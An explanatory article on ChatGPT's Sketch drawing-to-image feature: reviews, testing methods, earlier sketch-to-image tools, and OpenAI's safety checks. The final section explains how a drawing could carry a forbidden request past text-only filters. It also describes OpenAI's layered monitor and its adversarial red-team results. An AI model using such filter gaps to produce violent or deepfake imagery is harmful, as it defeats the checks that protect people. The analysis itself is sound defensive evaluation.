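In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT’s Images 2.5* (2026), Elton Jones lists his seven favourite prompts from the fun ideas ChatGPT gave him for trying the update. One is for Sketch. Despite the headline, he shows results for only two others, a 1980s-style portrait and an action movie poster, both based on photos of himself. He was pleased with both, but the article gives no evidence of how well the Sketch prompt works.

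The prompt is still interesting as an attempt to specify which parts of a bad drawing the model should keep, namely "the basic shapes, positioning, and idea." The model is then supposed to turn the drawing into a detailed fantasy scene with dramatic lighting, believable textures and the quality of professional concept art. The prompt ends with "Do not “fix” the underlying concept — make my terrible drawing look intentionally awesome."

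The instruction about shapes and positions is clear. The one about fixing is less clear because it protects the concept rather than the lines. If someone draws a dragon with one wing much smaller than the other, the instruction doesn't specify whether the small wing is part of the concept, although the word "intentionally" probably makes the model slightly more likely to keep it.

People who use this prompt should replace the general instruction with the specific thing they want to keep, such as "the left wing is half the size of the right one". They should also change the style unless they want fantasy art, because the unchanged prompt might turn the bedroom plan from earlier into a fantasy bedroom.

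The prompt isn't more reliable just because ChatGPT wrote it, since a language model can write a plausible prompt for an image tool without having tried it. Jones could have tested the prompt by running the same doodle with and without its last sentence.

Tom's Guide returned to Sketch on 17 October with a how-to by David Crookes. He presents drawing as a way to avoid spending ages on long, complex prompts. Barlow saw the same advantage, which is as much about effort as about the quality of the picture. The article is not a timed comparison of drawing and typing.

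### Tests with uploaded drawings

A few tests of earlier OpenAI models with drawings give some idea of what to expect from Sketch. Artificial Ideas, a website with guides to AI tools, gave Images 2.0 a pencil drawing of an oak leaf and asked for a copper etching. The model produced a sepia etching with crosshatched shading and recognisable veins. The testers found that it preserved the composition and changed the medium convincingly, and they ranked it narrowly ahead of Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Seedream on both counts.

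This is a comparison with rivals, which the reviews of Sketch lack, but it used the previous model and an uploaded picture. Turning a pencil drawing of a leaf into an etching also differs from turning a doodle into a photo. The drawing and the etching are both line art, so the model can keep nearly every line without having to identify which ones are mistakes.

Amanda Caswell's account in Tom's Guide of uploading her children's drawings is older still, but more useful in one way, because it describes what went wrong, including the near-copies and the sinister stick figure. None of the launch reviews describes a failed drawing. The model may have improved a lot since Caswell's test, but she also tried more drawings, so she was more likely to find failures.

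Few complaints from ordinary users about Sketch ignoring or over-correcting their drawings can be found, but this is weak evidence that these problems are rare. Someone who gets a bad picture from a ten-second doodle is more likely to redraw it than to write about it online, and people who do complain may blame ChatGPT's images in general without mentioning Sketch.

### How much five drawings can prove

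Suppose we count all five drawings as successes. This is generous, since Barlow doesn't assess his sign. If Sketch fails on a fraction $f$ of drawings, and each drawing is an independent try, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-f)^n$. We can then ask how high the failure rate could be and still give such a run at least 5% of the time:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate that fits |
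|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |

Five successes are therefore consistent with either a tool that nearly always works or one that fails on four out of ten drawings. A user who draws something every week would quickly notice the difference.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers publish their first attempt, and they may not. If Sketch gets a certain drawing right only 30% of the time, someone who tries it five times has a chance of $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, of getting at least one good picture. A reporter with room for one image will pick the best. The published picture shows that a good result is possible, but not how many attempts it took.

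The lack of badly deformed images in the reviews, such as a cat with two heads, is still mild evidence that Images 2.5 doesn't often produce them from simple doodles. Such images are entertaining, so reporters would have had a good reason to publish them. It is much weaker evidence that subtle errors are rare, because hardly anyone would notice or report a cat that faces the wrong way.

The choice of subjects is probably a bigger problem than the small number. OpenAI suggests using Sketch for funny doodles, rooms and outfits. The cat is a funny doodle, but none of the reviewers describes drawing a room or an outfit, where a drawing should help most and errors matter most. A bedroom picture with the bed on the wrong side is useless to someone rearranging furniture, while a cat picture can still be good if the tail is slightly different.

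OpenAI also presents Sketch as a way to get the final image closer to what the user has in mind. No reviewer tested this, which would require comparing at least one image made with a drawing to one made from words alone and judging which is closer. The reviewers also used Images 2.5, and ChatGPT now uses Images 2.6, so even their positive results may be out of date, and Sketch may now work better or worse than they found.

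### A simple test that would show more

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could fill many of these gaps in an afternoon or two. The test needs five drawings, each with a list of five yes-or-no facts written down before any picture is made. One fact on each list should be a deliberate oddity that the model is likely to correct. For example:

- a cat that faces left, with one bent ear
- a bedroom with the desk blocking the door
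- a jacket with one sleeve longer than the other
- two houses, one upright and one leaning
- a dog with five legs

Each of the two houses is a check on the other. If both come out straight, the model has over-corrected, and if both lean, it may be copying every wobble. Only a picture with the correct house straight and the other leaning shows that the model distinguished between them.

The tester then asks for pictures in three ways:

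| Request | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Drawing plus a short prompt, such as "make this a realistic photo of a cat" | How Sketch works in normal use |
| The short prompt without the drawing | How many of the facts appear anyway |
| A careful written description without the drawing | Whether drawing works better than typing |

Making four pictures for each drawing and each type of request gives 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 pictures. Every request should go in a new chat, with ChatGPT's memory switched off, because earlier messages can affect the picture. The tester should keep all 60, including the ugly ones. A friend who doesn't know which request produced which picture can then check them against the lists.

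Suppose the results look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Request | Ordinary facts kept | Oddities kept |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing plus short prompt | 75% | 30% |
| Short prompt only | 35% | 0% |
| Written description only | 70% | 60% |

Here the drawing gives much better results than the short prompt, so ChatGPT isn't ignoring it. The drawing conveys ordinary facts about as well as the written description does, but loses most of the oddities. It would make sense to draw the scene and mention anything strange in words. If the first two rows were nearly the same, drawing would be of little use.

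The tester should also time the drawing and the typing, because Barlow and Crookes both recommend Sketch for saving effort. If a drawing takes thirty seconds and a description that produces an equally accurate image takes four minutes, Sketch is the better choice.

Five drawings are still too few to detect small differences. Four pictures from the same drawing are likely to share a mistake, so they tell us less than four separate drawings would. If the tester has more time, it's better to add drawings, preferably by other people with different levels of skill, than to make more pictures from the same ones. To compare Sketch with another image generator, the tester can take a screenshot of each drawing and upload it there with the same prompt.

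Developers could run much of this automatically through the API, for example with Willison's command-line tool. At the token counts estimated earlier for Images 2.6, the 60 pictures would cost less than $2. The API also lets developers choose the model, so they could compare versions 2.5 and 2.6 on the same drawings. But this would test only the image model. Sketch has its own canvas and ready-made prompt, and ChatGPT may rewrite the request before it reaches the model, so at least some of the drawings should also go through the app.

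## Earlier drawing-to-image tools from other companies

Anyone with a web browser could turn a drawing into a photo-like picture more than nine years before Sketch. The tools released since then differ widely in what drawn lines and colours mean and in how much text the user has to write.

### Cats from outlines, 2017

In late 2016, Phillip Isola and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed pix2pix, a method for training an image generator on pairs of pictures, such as the outline of a handbag and a photo of the same handbag. In February 2017, the programmer Christopher Hesse used it for "edges to cats", a free web demo with no text field. The user drew an outline in one box and clicked a button, and a cat appeared in a second box.

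Hesse trained the cat version on about 2,000 stock photos. A program traced the outlines from the photos, so every line in the training data followed a real edge, as was later true for ControlNet.

Pix2pix is a GAN, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator makes a picture from the outline. The discriminator gets the outline together with either the real photo or the generated picture, and learns to tell which of the two it has. Training adjusts the generator to reduce this penalty:

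$$\text{penalty} = A\big(x, G(x)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert y - G(x)\rVert_1$$

- $x$ is the outline, $y$ is the real photo and $G(x)$ is the generated picture.
- $A$ is high when the discriminator recognises the picture as generated.
- $\lVert y - G(x)\rVert_1$ is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the photo and the generated picture.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much that difference counts. The Berkeley team used 100.

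Training on the pixel difference alone produces blurry pictures. The same outline could belong to a ginger cat or a grey one, and a muddy colour in between keeps the average error low. Real photos aren't muddy, so the discriminator can easily identify such a picture as fake, which pushes the generator to produce one fur colour or the other.

The discriminator scored the 256-pixel-wide picture in patches about 70 pixels wide, so every patch could contain convincing fur even if the animal had three eyes. This probably explains some of the demo's more alarming results, and Hesse warned visitors about nightmarish faces. The generator had also been trained only on cats, so a drawing of a loaf of bread came back covered in fur, with its outline almost unchanged.

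Edges to cats kept a drawing's outline but often lost the object it showed. Its code is public, so people can run it even if Hesse's page goes offline.

### Nvidia's GauGAN and Canvas, 2019 and 2021

The chipmaker Nvidia introduced GauGAN in March 2019. The user paints areas of flat colour, each standing for a material such as sky, rock, water or grass, and GauGAN turns them into a realistic landscape. It needs no written description because its developers fixed the meaning of every colour before training. Colours also served as labels in the bedroom plan, but the user had to explain them in the prompt.

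Image generators normally rescale the numbers inside the network as they go, by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. This keeps training stable, but it can erase a flat area of colour. Suppose the user covers the whole canvas with sky, and a layer turns this into the value 5 everywhere. Subtracting the average leaves 0. A canvas full of grass might give 9 everywhere, and that also becomes 0, so the generator can no longer tell sky from grass. GauGAN puts the information back after the rescaling:

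$$h' = \gamma(m)\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta(m)$$

Here $h$ is a value inside the network, $\mu$ (mu) is the average and $\sigma$ (sigma) is the spread. The numbers $\gamma(m)$ and $\beta(m)$ depend on $m$, the material the user painted at that spot. If $\beta$ is 2 for sky and −1 for grass, the two canvases now give different values.

GauGAN keeps the position and boundary of each area and generates the rest. The areas also affect one another. In Nvidia's example, changing the ground from grass to snow made the whole scene wintry and removed the leaves from a tree. A line-following add-on lacks information about what each area is, because a line marks only where something ends.

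GauGAN is limited to a fixed list of materials. It suits hills and lakes, but it has no colour for a particular armchair or a five-legged dog. In November 2021 Nvidia added text input with GauGAN2, which let users combine a written description with painted areas and lines.

Canvas, a Windows app that Nvidia released as a test version in June 2021, used the same technology. It started with 15 materials and updated the landscape while the user painted. The app was free but required an Nvidia RTX graphics card, which usually cost several hundred dollars. Nvidia later added more materials and 360-degree panoramas. It is unclear whether Nvidia still supports Canvas in late 2026.

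### Stable Doodle, July 2023

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, made Stable Doodle, a tool much closer to Sketch. It combined the SDXL model with T2I-Adapter, the lighter alternative to ControlNet, and ran on Clipdrop's website and in its phone apps.

Stable Doodle users drew black lines on a white canvas, described the drawing in a text box, chose one of 14 styles such as origami or anime, and clicked a button. After a few seconds, three images appeared in a grid next to the original. TechRadar's *Stable Doodle AI can turn doodlers into artists* reports that people without an account could make only three requests before a 21-hour wait. The limit seemed to disappear with a free account. The site didn't save drawings or results, so users had to download anything they wanted to keep.

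According to SlashGear's *Stable Doodle AI Wants To Turn Your Rough Sketches Into Real Art*, Stable Doodle's paid tier generated images faster. Free users could download watermarked images at 2,048 by 2,048 pixels.

The most useful test is in Gizmodo's *Stable Doodle Turns Your Dumbest Scribbles Into Off-Putting AI Art*. Stable Doodle did well with a scribbled duck on a lake. When the reporter added that the duck was smoking a cigarette, the tool put lumps of steaming coal in its beak. A smoking duck would have been hard for any image model of that time, so the drawing may not have caused the error.

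Gizmodo's other drawing showed a tree surrounded by stumps, with a creature in a small hollow in the trunk. The prompt was only "A tree in winter surrounded by tree stumps". About half the images included the hollow, and none included the creature. The tool also didn't keep the stumps where the reporter had drawn them.

The prompt didn't mention the hollow, so in the images that had one, it almost certainly came from the drawing. This suggests that Stable Doodle used the lines, but a detail that the user drew and didn't name had roughly an even chance of appearing in the image. A tiny creature made of a few strokes was much less likely to appear. If the reporter had written "with an owl in a hollow", the result would probably have been better, but it would have been hard to tell whether the owl came from the drawing or the words.

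TechRadar also cites other reports that the tool seemed to rely more on the text than on the drawing. In its own test, TechRadar found that clean drawings improved the chances of a clean image, and that its results had more errors than Stability AI's samples. Stability AI warned that accuracy could vary with the complexity of the scene.

For Laptop Mag's *Free AI tool transforms your ugly sketches into masterpieces*, Kimberly Gedeon drew a portrait of her boss with a laptop trackpad, asked for an action film poster, and was delighted with the result. But her prompt also described the woman's skin colour, red headphones, dimples and bun, so most of what made the poster recognisable could have come from the words rather than the drawing. The Verge's cat is weak evidence for Sketch for the same reason.

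Stable Doodle couldn't import a drawing from paper. Stability AI planned to add uploads and uses for particular professions, such as estate agency. In February 2024, it sold Clipdrop to Jasper, a company that makes AI writing software. It is uncertain whether Clipdrop still offers the tool in its original form. The open models behind it are still available, and a programmer could use them to build something very similar.

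### Krea's live canvas, late 2023

With Stable Doodle, users had to finish a drawing before they could see the resulting picture. Krea, an American start-up, introduced a canvas in late 2023 that makes a new picture after nearly every change. The user writes a prompt and, on one side of the screen, paints strokes, places coloured shapes or adds existing images. The generated picture appears on the other side. If a brown oval meant to be a dog comes out as a potato, the user can see this immediately and add ears.

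Researchers made this speed possible by training diffusion models to work in fewer steps. An ordinary model of the time might remove noise in 40 steps, while the fast versions took about four. If each step takes 30 milliseconds, the wait falls from 1.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, which is short enough that the image seems to change as the user draws.

Krea also has a strength slider. At a low setting, the result stays close to the painted shapes and colours, and at a high setting it can differ more from them. The slider resembles the starting noise level in SDEdit. Krea offers limited free use and sells subscriptions for more.

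The main benefit of a live picture is that the user can correct a misunderstanding before spending time on the rest of the drawing. The picture itself isn't necessarily better. Basu and colleagues found that extra strokes can make it less realistic, and fast models tend to lose some detail.

A live canvas would be expensive with a model like the one behind Sketch. If a drawing had 40 strokes and each one triggered a new picture, the total would be about $1.32 at the earlier API estimate of about 3.3 cents a picture, and the user would look at most of those pictures for a second or less. Each picture also takes at least several seconds to generate, so the canvas would soon fall behind the drawing. This may be why OpenAI has the user finish the drawing first.

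### Cocreator in Microsoft Paint, 2024

Microsoft added a nearly live drawing-to-image feature called Cocreator to Paint in May 2024. The company had earlier used the name for a Paint feature that made images from text alone. The user draws on Paint's normal canvas, types a description and chooses a style. The generated picture appears in a panel beside the drawing and changes as the drawing does.

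Its most relevant feature is the creativity slider, which Microsoft describes as running from more literal to more expressive. The slider gives beginners a simple way to control the same trade-off as Navard and colleagues' knob. Someone who likes the layout of their drawing can start near the literal end and move the slider toward the expressive end until the crooked walls straighten.

Cocreator requires a Copilot+ PC, a Windows computer with a chip designed to run AI models. The image model runs on the computer itself, but users must sign in to a Microsoft account and be online for safety checks. Users don't pay per picture, so the main cost is the computer. Cocreator was still part of Paint in 2025, alongside newer AI tools for erasing objects and making stickers.

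Barlow's comparison of Sketch to the MS Paint of 1995 slightly understates Paint's later abilities. By 2024, Paint had a control that OpenAI doesn't document for Sketch.

### Samsung's Sketch to Image, 2024 to 2026

Samsung launched Sketch to Image with its folding phones in July 2024. In the Samsung Notes app, people can turn a drawing on a blank page into a finished image. In the Gallery app, they can draw something on a photo, and the tool makes it look like part of the scene.

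Samsung's *Use AI Drawing Assist on Galaxy phones and tablets* explains how to turn a drawing into an image in Notes or on a photo. In Notes, the user draws with a finger or the S Pen, Samsung's stylus, and then traces around the drawing to select it. They choose a style, such as 3D cartoon or etching, enter a description and tap Generate. The result can replace the drawing or go below it. The instructions for photos don't include a step for entering a description. If the user draws a boat on a picture of a beach and taps Generate, the model has to recognise the boat from the lines and the surroundings.

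A curved line and a triangle that might be a hat on a blank page are most likely a boat when drawn on the water in a beach scene. Sketch users start with an empty canvas, so they have to supply this kind of context in the prompt or earlier in the conversation.

When drawing on a photo, users can choose a colour, erase, undo and redo. OpenAI lists the same controls for Sketch, except redo.

In TechRadar's *Samsung Galaxy AI's coolest feature stopped my dentist in her tracks*, the reviewer found that Samsung's tool worked best on simple line drawings and struggled with more detailed ones, including his sketch of Notre Dame, so he drew a tooth for his dentist. In *Check out the power of Galaxy AI's Sketch to Image feature*, Matei (2024) tried a larger set of doodles for the Samsung news site SamMobile. Some failed, but he considered most of the results at least satisfactory. His report is more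 informative than the launch reviews of Sketch, which mention no failures.

In *I've been testing the Galaxy Z Fold 6 for a week*, Tom's Guide's global editor, Spoonauer, describes adding a dinosaur to a photo of Manhattan. He thought the attempt remarkably good, although the dinosaur looked a bit like an oversized action figure. The model had recognised the object and put it in the right place, but it hadn't matched the realism of the photo. This problem is specific to drawing on photos, because people may take a slightly plastic look for a style when the whole scene shares it, but not when the rest of the scene is a real street.

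Samsung extended Sketch to Image in early 2025 and called the new version Drawing Assist. Android Authority's *I tried the Galaxy S25's Drawing Assist* (2025) describes Sketch to Image as limited by the user's drawing ability. Drawing Assist could also start from a photo or a text description. For people who can't draw recognisable objects, the text option is a bigger improvement than a better sketch model. The reviewer preferred Drawing Assist to Pixel Studio, Google's image app for its own phones.

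The tool is now part of Creative studio. Samsung uses both names on its April 2026 support page, where it says it sends the drawing to a server to make the image but doesn't store it there. On the Galaxy S26 phones, Samsung presents Creative studio as a single place to make stickers, invitations and wallpapers from a sketch, a photo or a prompt.

A reviewer for Android Authority called it one of their favourite features of the S26 Ultra, mainly because drawing with the S Pen felt more creative than typing a prompt and waiting. The reviewer described their own sketches as rough at best but was still happy with the images. About a year earlier, the site had complained that the user's skill limited what Sketch to Image could do. The model has probably become better at interpreting bad drawings, but comparing the two reviews can't show how much, because the reviewers and their drawings were different.

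Samsung's basic AI features are free on supported phones and tablets. Users need a Samsung account, and the finished images carry a watermark.

### Apple's Image Wand, December 2024

Apple added Image Wand to its Notes app in December 2024. The user makes a rough sketch, selects the wand and circles the sketch. Notes then offers a finished image in an illustrated style, which the user can refine with a description. If the user circles an empty space instead, the tool bases the image on the surrounding notes.

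Image Wand uses nearby notes as context for a sketch, which makes it an early example of a drawing tool that uses text the user wrote for another purpose. A biology student who sketches a wobbly oval under the heading "Mitochondria" doesn't have to explain what the oval represents. ChatGPT can use an earlier conversation in a similar way, but it has much more text to work with and can discuss the result afterwards.

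SamMobile compared Apple's and Samsung's tools in May 2025 and found that both could make an image from a drawing, a photo or text. Samsung put all three options on one screen with the available styles underneath, while Apple split them between Image Wand and a separate app, Image Playground. SamMobile found Samsung's layout much easier to understand. The site specialises in Samsung products, but anyone can easily check the difference in layout.

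Apple doesn't charge separately for Image Wand. It is part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that works only on fairly recent iPhones, iPads and Macs.

### Google's experiments and Gemini's markup tool

Google has offered several ways to draw for an AI model, but most of them lie outside Gemini, its general chat assistant.

Google Arts & Culture's *Doodle Guide* is a November 2024 experiment by the artist Gaël Hugo. The user sketches on a canvas, and Gemini analyses the drawing and writes feedback and tips, which the user hears as audio. Google's AI also makes a sketch-style image from the drawing to suggest improvements. This image is meant to help the user go back and draw better, whereas in Sketch the finished image is the goal.

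In 2025, Google's developer team shared a small open-source app called Gemini Co-Drawing. According to the Taiwanese technology site Kocpc, the user sketches a rough outline and describes what they want, and the model completes the drawing. The app used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could read and make pictures itself. The idea is very close to Sketch, which also connects a canvas to a multimodal model, and the app came out well over a year earlier. But users needed an API key, a code that gives a program access to Google's models, so it mostly reached developers and hobbyists.

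Google added drawing to the Gemini app on 18 December 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5. In *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in December's Gemini Drop* (2025), Google invites users to circle, draw or annotate directly on an image to show where Gemini should make changes. Payne's *I absolutely love the precision of this new image editing feature* (2025) explains that users open the editor, called "Mark up", by adding an image to the prompt and selecting it. Its two main tools are Text and Sketch, and the latter has the same name as ChatGPT's feature. The editor works on Android, iOS and the web.

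Gemini had a tool named Sketch almost nine months before ChatGPT did, but Gemini's tool does what ChatGPT's Markup does. Another name that is easy to mix up is Canvas, a Gemini feature that Google's *Here are 4 things you didn’t know you could do with Gemini* (2026) describes as a place to build web apps, make study tools and refine writing.

People can also use Gemini's markup to show what something should look like, not only to point. In Tom's Guide's *I tested Google's Nano Banana*, the reviewer drew a snowman on a photo and asked in writing for the rest of the scene to become a winter wonderland. In another test, she drew a Santa hat and socks on her son, turned the remote control in his hand into a candy cane and asked for snow. She found that combining a doodle with a written prompt could improve the image. The snowman drawing served as a reference, much as a drawing does in Sketch,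 though the photo supplied the setting.

According to Tom's Guide's *Nano Banana now lets you draw prompts directly on your photos*, Google had tried the approach before in Whisk, one of its lesser-known experimental tools.

Gemini's markup tools require the user to supply an image, which is an important limitation for drawing from scratch. Android Authority reported in March 2026 that the tools appeared only for attached images, not for ones Gemini had made. The site had found unfinished code for extending them to generated images, but it did not report a blank canvas.

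As a workaround, a user could attach a plain white picture, open the markup editor, draw a room on it and ask Gemini to turn the drawing into a photo. Based on Payne's description of the editor, this should work much like Sketch, but the user has to find a white picture first, and few people will think to do this.

*Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds* (Keverenge, 2026) covers the newest model, which Google released on 8 December 2026. The model can find an object's boundaries from a tap, a doodle or a text prompt, so a rough circle around a lamp should select the lamp rather than everything inside the circle. By contrast, OpenAI warns that selections in ChatGPT can spill over into the surrounding area.

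Nano Banana 3 can also separate a flat picture into layers and fill in whatever was hidden behind each object, so users can move the objects. Someone can ask for any bedroom and move the bed afterwards instead of drawing where it should go. Drawing is still quicker if ten things have to be in particular places, but moving one misplaced object seems much easier than redrawing the room.

In late November, Google's *Nano Banana 2.1* listed the basic image model as free and version 2.1 as available only to paying subscribers. Nano Banana 3, by contrast, is available to all Gemini users aged 18 and over, with limits that depend on the subscription. Gemini can make up to four images from one prompt, or up to ten for Pro and Ultra subscribers. Several images help when a drawing is ambiguous, because the user can compare interpretations and choose one.

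### How the tools compare with Sketch

The table covers features the companies have documented. "None documented" means a feature may exist, but the company doesn't mention it in its instructions. Prices exclude the cost of a phone or computer unless the tool needs special hardware.

| Tool | Where the user draws | When the picture appears | Strength setting | Later changes by conversation | Price |
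|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketch** (2026) | Blank canvas in ChatGPT | After each request | None documented | Yes | All plans, including free |
| **Edges to cats** (2017) | Box on a web page | After each click | None | No | Free |
| **Nvidia Canvas** (2021) | Windows app | Live | None documented | No | Free, but needs an RTX graphics card |
| **Stable Doodle** (2023) | Clipdrop website or app | After each request | None documented | No | Free, with a paid tier for speed |
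| **Krea** (2023) | Website | Live | Yes | Not in the live canvas | Limited free use, then a subscription |
| **Paint Cocreator** (2024) | Paint | Nearly live | Yes, the creativity slider | No | Included with a Copilot+ PC |
| **Samsung Creative studio** (2024, as Sketch to Image) | Notes or a photo | After each request | None documented | None documented | Basic features free |
| **Apple Image Wand** (2024) | Notes | After each request | None documented | None documented | Included on supported devices |
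| **Gemini markup** (2025) | On an attached image | After each request | None documented | Yes | Free with limits, more with a subscription |

The two tools with a strength setting also update the image live or nearly live. A slider is much more useful when the user can see its effect immediately. A complex image in ChatGPT can take a few minutes, so trying five settings would take longer than writing a sentence about which lines matter.

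Only ChatGPT and Gemini let the user discuss the result. With Stable Doodle, a user who disliked only the colour of the sky had to change the prompt and generate the whole picture again, which could lose the parts they liked. With Sketch, they can ask for a different sky and keep the rest, provided the model changes nothing else.

The best tool today depends on what the user already has. A Galaxy owner can add a drawn boat to a holiday photo in the Gallery app. A designer who changes the composition every few seconds will probably prefer Krea or Paint. Sketch best suits people who already use ChatGPT and expect to keep revising the picture, or who want it to fit a story or plan from the same conversation.

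None of the reviews tests the same drawing in several of these tools. The tests also come from different years, so the creature missing from Gizmodo's Stable Doodle test doesn't show that Sketch handles small details better. Stable Doodle might have done as well with a newer model.

### What is new in Sketch

Nearly every part of Sketch existed in earlier tools. Hesse's demo turned outlines into pictures in 2017, and GauGAN2 combined drawing with text in 2021. In 2023, Stable Doodle offered almost the same sequence as Sketch, with drawing followed by describing and generating. Gemini Co-Drawing connected a canvas to a model that can interpret and generate images. ChatGPT accepted photos of drawings well before it had a canvas.

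AI chats also had drawing canvases before Sketch. Scholarly's *Chat Canvas*, a guide that was online by May 2026, describes a freehand drawing tool in the chat of its AI study service. The tool has a pen, an eraser, colours, undo and redo, and a slider for line thickness. Students draw a diagram or an equation, send it to the AI and ask questions about it. Like Sketch, it lets people draw in the chat, but the guide doesn't describe turning the drawing into a finished picture.

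Sketch may be the first tool to put a blank canvas inside a general chat assistant that turns the drawing into a finished picture and lets the user revise it by talking. Gemini is the most obvious candidate to have done this earlier. The April 2026 version of Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* covers prompts and uploaded images but no blank canvas. Google's page on Nano Banana 2.1 still didn't mention one in late November, more than two months after Sketch came out.

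This is fairly good evidence that Google hadn't promoted such a canvas, but weaker evidence that none existed. Help pages can be incomplete. OpenAI's, for example, leaves out using Sketch on a computer. Companies also test features on small groups of users without announcing them.

Establishing that Sketch was first would require searching the release notes of every other general chatbot that makes images. Besides Gemini, these include chatbots from Microsoft, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, whose apps often get new features before Western reviewers notice. OpenAI calls Sketch "a new feature" in its announcement and doesn't claim that no other assistant had one.

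## Safety checks on drawings and labels on the results

A user can request something through a drawing without describing it in the accompanying text. For example, someone could draw one stick figure stabbing another and send it with ChatGPT's ready-made prompt. The prompt would be the same for a drawing of a kitten, so a filter that checked only text couldn't distinguish the two requests.

The meaning can also depend on the words and the drawing together. A sketch of a figure lying in a street is harmless on its own, and so is a politician's name, but a generator given both could produce a fake news photo.

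OpenAI (2025) listed turning one image into another among the new abilities of its GPT-4o generator that "pose new risks". Its main new concern with Images 2.5 is realism. The company warns that, without safeguards, the model could make more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events. A drawing, like a reference photo, gives the user more control over how such a scene is arranged.

### Three checks on each request

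In the system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI describes safeguards at three points, built on the ones it used for Images 2.0.

In the first check, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies before the request reaches the image model. If it finds a violation, ChatGPT refuses and doesn't start generating an image. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this check covers an attached drawing or only the text.

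The second is a monitor that checks all text and pictures sent to the image generator. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model and trained it to consider a prompt's intent as well as the content rules. If any input breaks the rules, the monitor stops the generation. The safeguards also analyze pictures and prompts together, which is meant to catch malicious edits. The politician example needs this kind of check. The monitor probably also checks drawings from Sketch, although OpenAI doesn't mention them when it describes this layer.

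Finally, the same monitor examines the finished image before the user sees it, and blocks the image if it breaks the rules.

This last check is probably the most useful one for rough drawings. A red scribble beside a stick figure could be blood, a scarf or a kite, and the monitor can't identify it any more reliably than the generator can. In the finished image, the scribble has become one of these things. The check also protects users who meant no harm, since the generator may turn a badly drawn scarf into a wound. But a user whose image fails the check gets nothing after waiting for it.

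OpenAI uses the same monitor to apply extra biology rules to all inputs and outputs. To check whether the image models had enough biological or cybersecurity skill to be dangerous, it adapted tests that it normally gives to language models. The image model had to produce a picture containing its written reasoning and an answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither Flare nor Sunburst reached OpenAI's "High" level in either field, but OpenAI chose to treat both as if they had reached it in biology. Automated systems and human reviewers also check conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse, and OpenAI suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern.

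### How often unsafe images got through

OpenAI tested the whole system automatically with adversarial prompts, which it had written to produce images that break its rules. For each prompt, the system either made a safe image, blocked the request or the image, or showed an unsafe image.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
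| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The last column is lower for both new models, but neither difference from Images 2.0 is statistically significant. The changes in the other two columns are statistically significant. Images 2.5 blocked fewer of these prompts than Images 2.0 and produced acceptable output more often.

Flare's lower rate of unsafe images doesn't seem to come from stricter blocking. Of the prompts that didn't end in a safe image, the system blocked about 95% with Sunburst and 93% with both Flare and Images 2.0. These shares only roughly measure how well the checks work, because some of the blocked requests might have produced safe images.

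Answering an unsafe request with a safe image is often better than refusing it, but the image can look like a failure to follow the drawing. For example, someone who sketches a gory battle may get a bloodless one and conclude that the model misread the sketch.

The 1.09% is not the share of all ChatGPT images that are unsafe, because most people don't send prompts designed to break the rules. The number of unsafe images shown in a week depends on three things:

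$$U = N \times a \times u$$

Here $N$ is the number of images requested, $a$ is the share of requests that are as adversarial as the test prompts, and $u$ is the rate from the test. OpenAI hasn't published $a$. If $a$ were one in 10,000, an invented figure, then 4 billion requests a week would include 400,000 adversarial ones, and about 4,400 unsafe images would get through at a rate of 1.09%.

Every prompt in the test was an attempt to get a forbidden image, so the test also doesn't measure how often the checks block a harmless one, such as a child's drawing of a pirate with a sword.

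#### Why a fourfold difference may mean little

For sexual content, the rate of unsafe images fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst. These rates are probably based on only a few unsafe images. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages would fit a set of 193, with four unsafe images from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst.

OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits a comparison where both models get the same prompts. It ignores every prompt on which the two models did equally well or badly. If the models are really equally safe, each remaining prompt is like a coin toss, and the test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

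$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

- $n$ is the number of prompts on which exactly one of the two models showed an unsafe image.
- $k$ is how many of those failures belong to the model with fewer of them.
- $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ prompts out of $n$.

If Sunburst failed on a different prompt from the four that Images 2.0 failed on, then $n$ is 5, $k$ is 1, and $p = 2 \times (1 + 5)/32$, or about 0.38. If it failed on one of the same four, then $n$ is 3, $k$ is 0, and $p$ is 0.25. Both values are well above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a difference significant.

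Failures were most common for requests about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, where Sunburst showed an unsafe image 2.86% of the time and Flare 3.27%, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. OpenAI describes its minor regressions as not statistically significant, which is fair, but the same caution applies to the improvements.

Comparing results from different cards is riskier still. In its April 2026 card for Images 2.0, OpenAI reported that 27 of 3,112 images (0.87%) were unsafe and undetected. In September it reported a rate of 1.64% for the same model. The model may not have become less safe. OpenAI has changed its evaluations to focus more on whether an image would do real harm and less on whether it matches a forbidden category, and it may also have used harder prompts. It also warns that its automatic labels can be wrong.

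### The missing result for drawings

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 lists sketch-based generation as a new feature but gives no separate safety result for drawings. The closest result is for a category called "Other", which includes "image-based requests". Sunburst showed an unsafe image in 1.64% of cases in this category, Flare in 1.53% and Images 2.0 in 2.08%.

This category is too mixed to show much about Sketch. It also contains religious figures, religious satire, compromising depictions of real people and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the prompts included an image, or whether any of those images were drawings. A monitor can recognise a photograph much more easily than a rough sketch, so a good result on photos might not hold for drawings.

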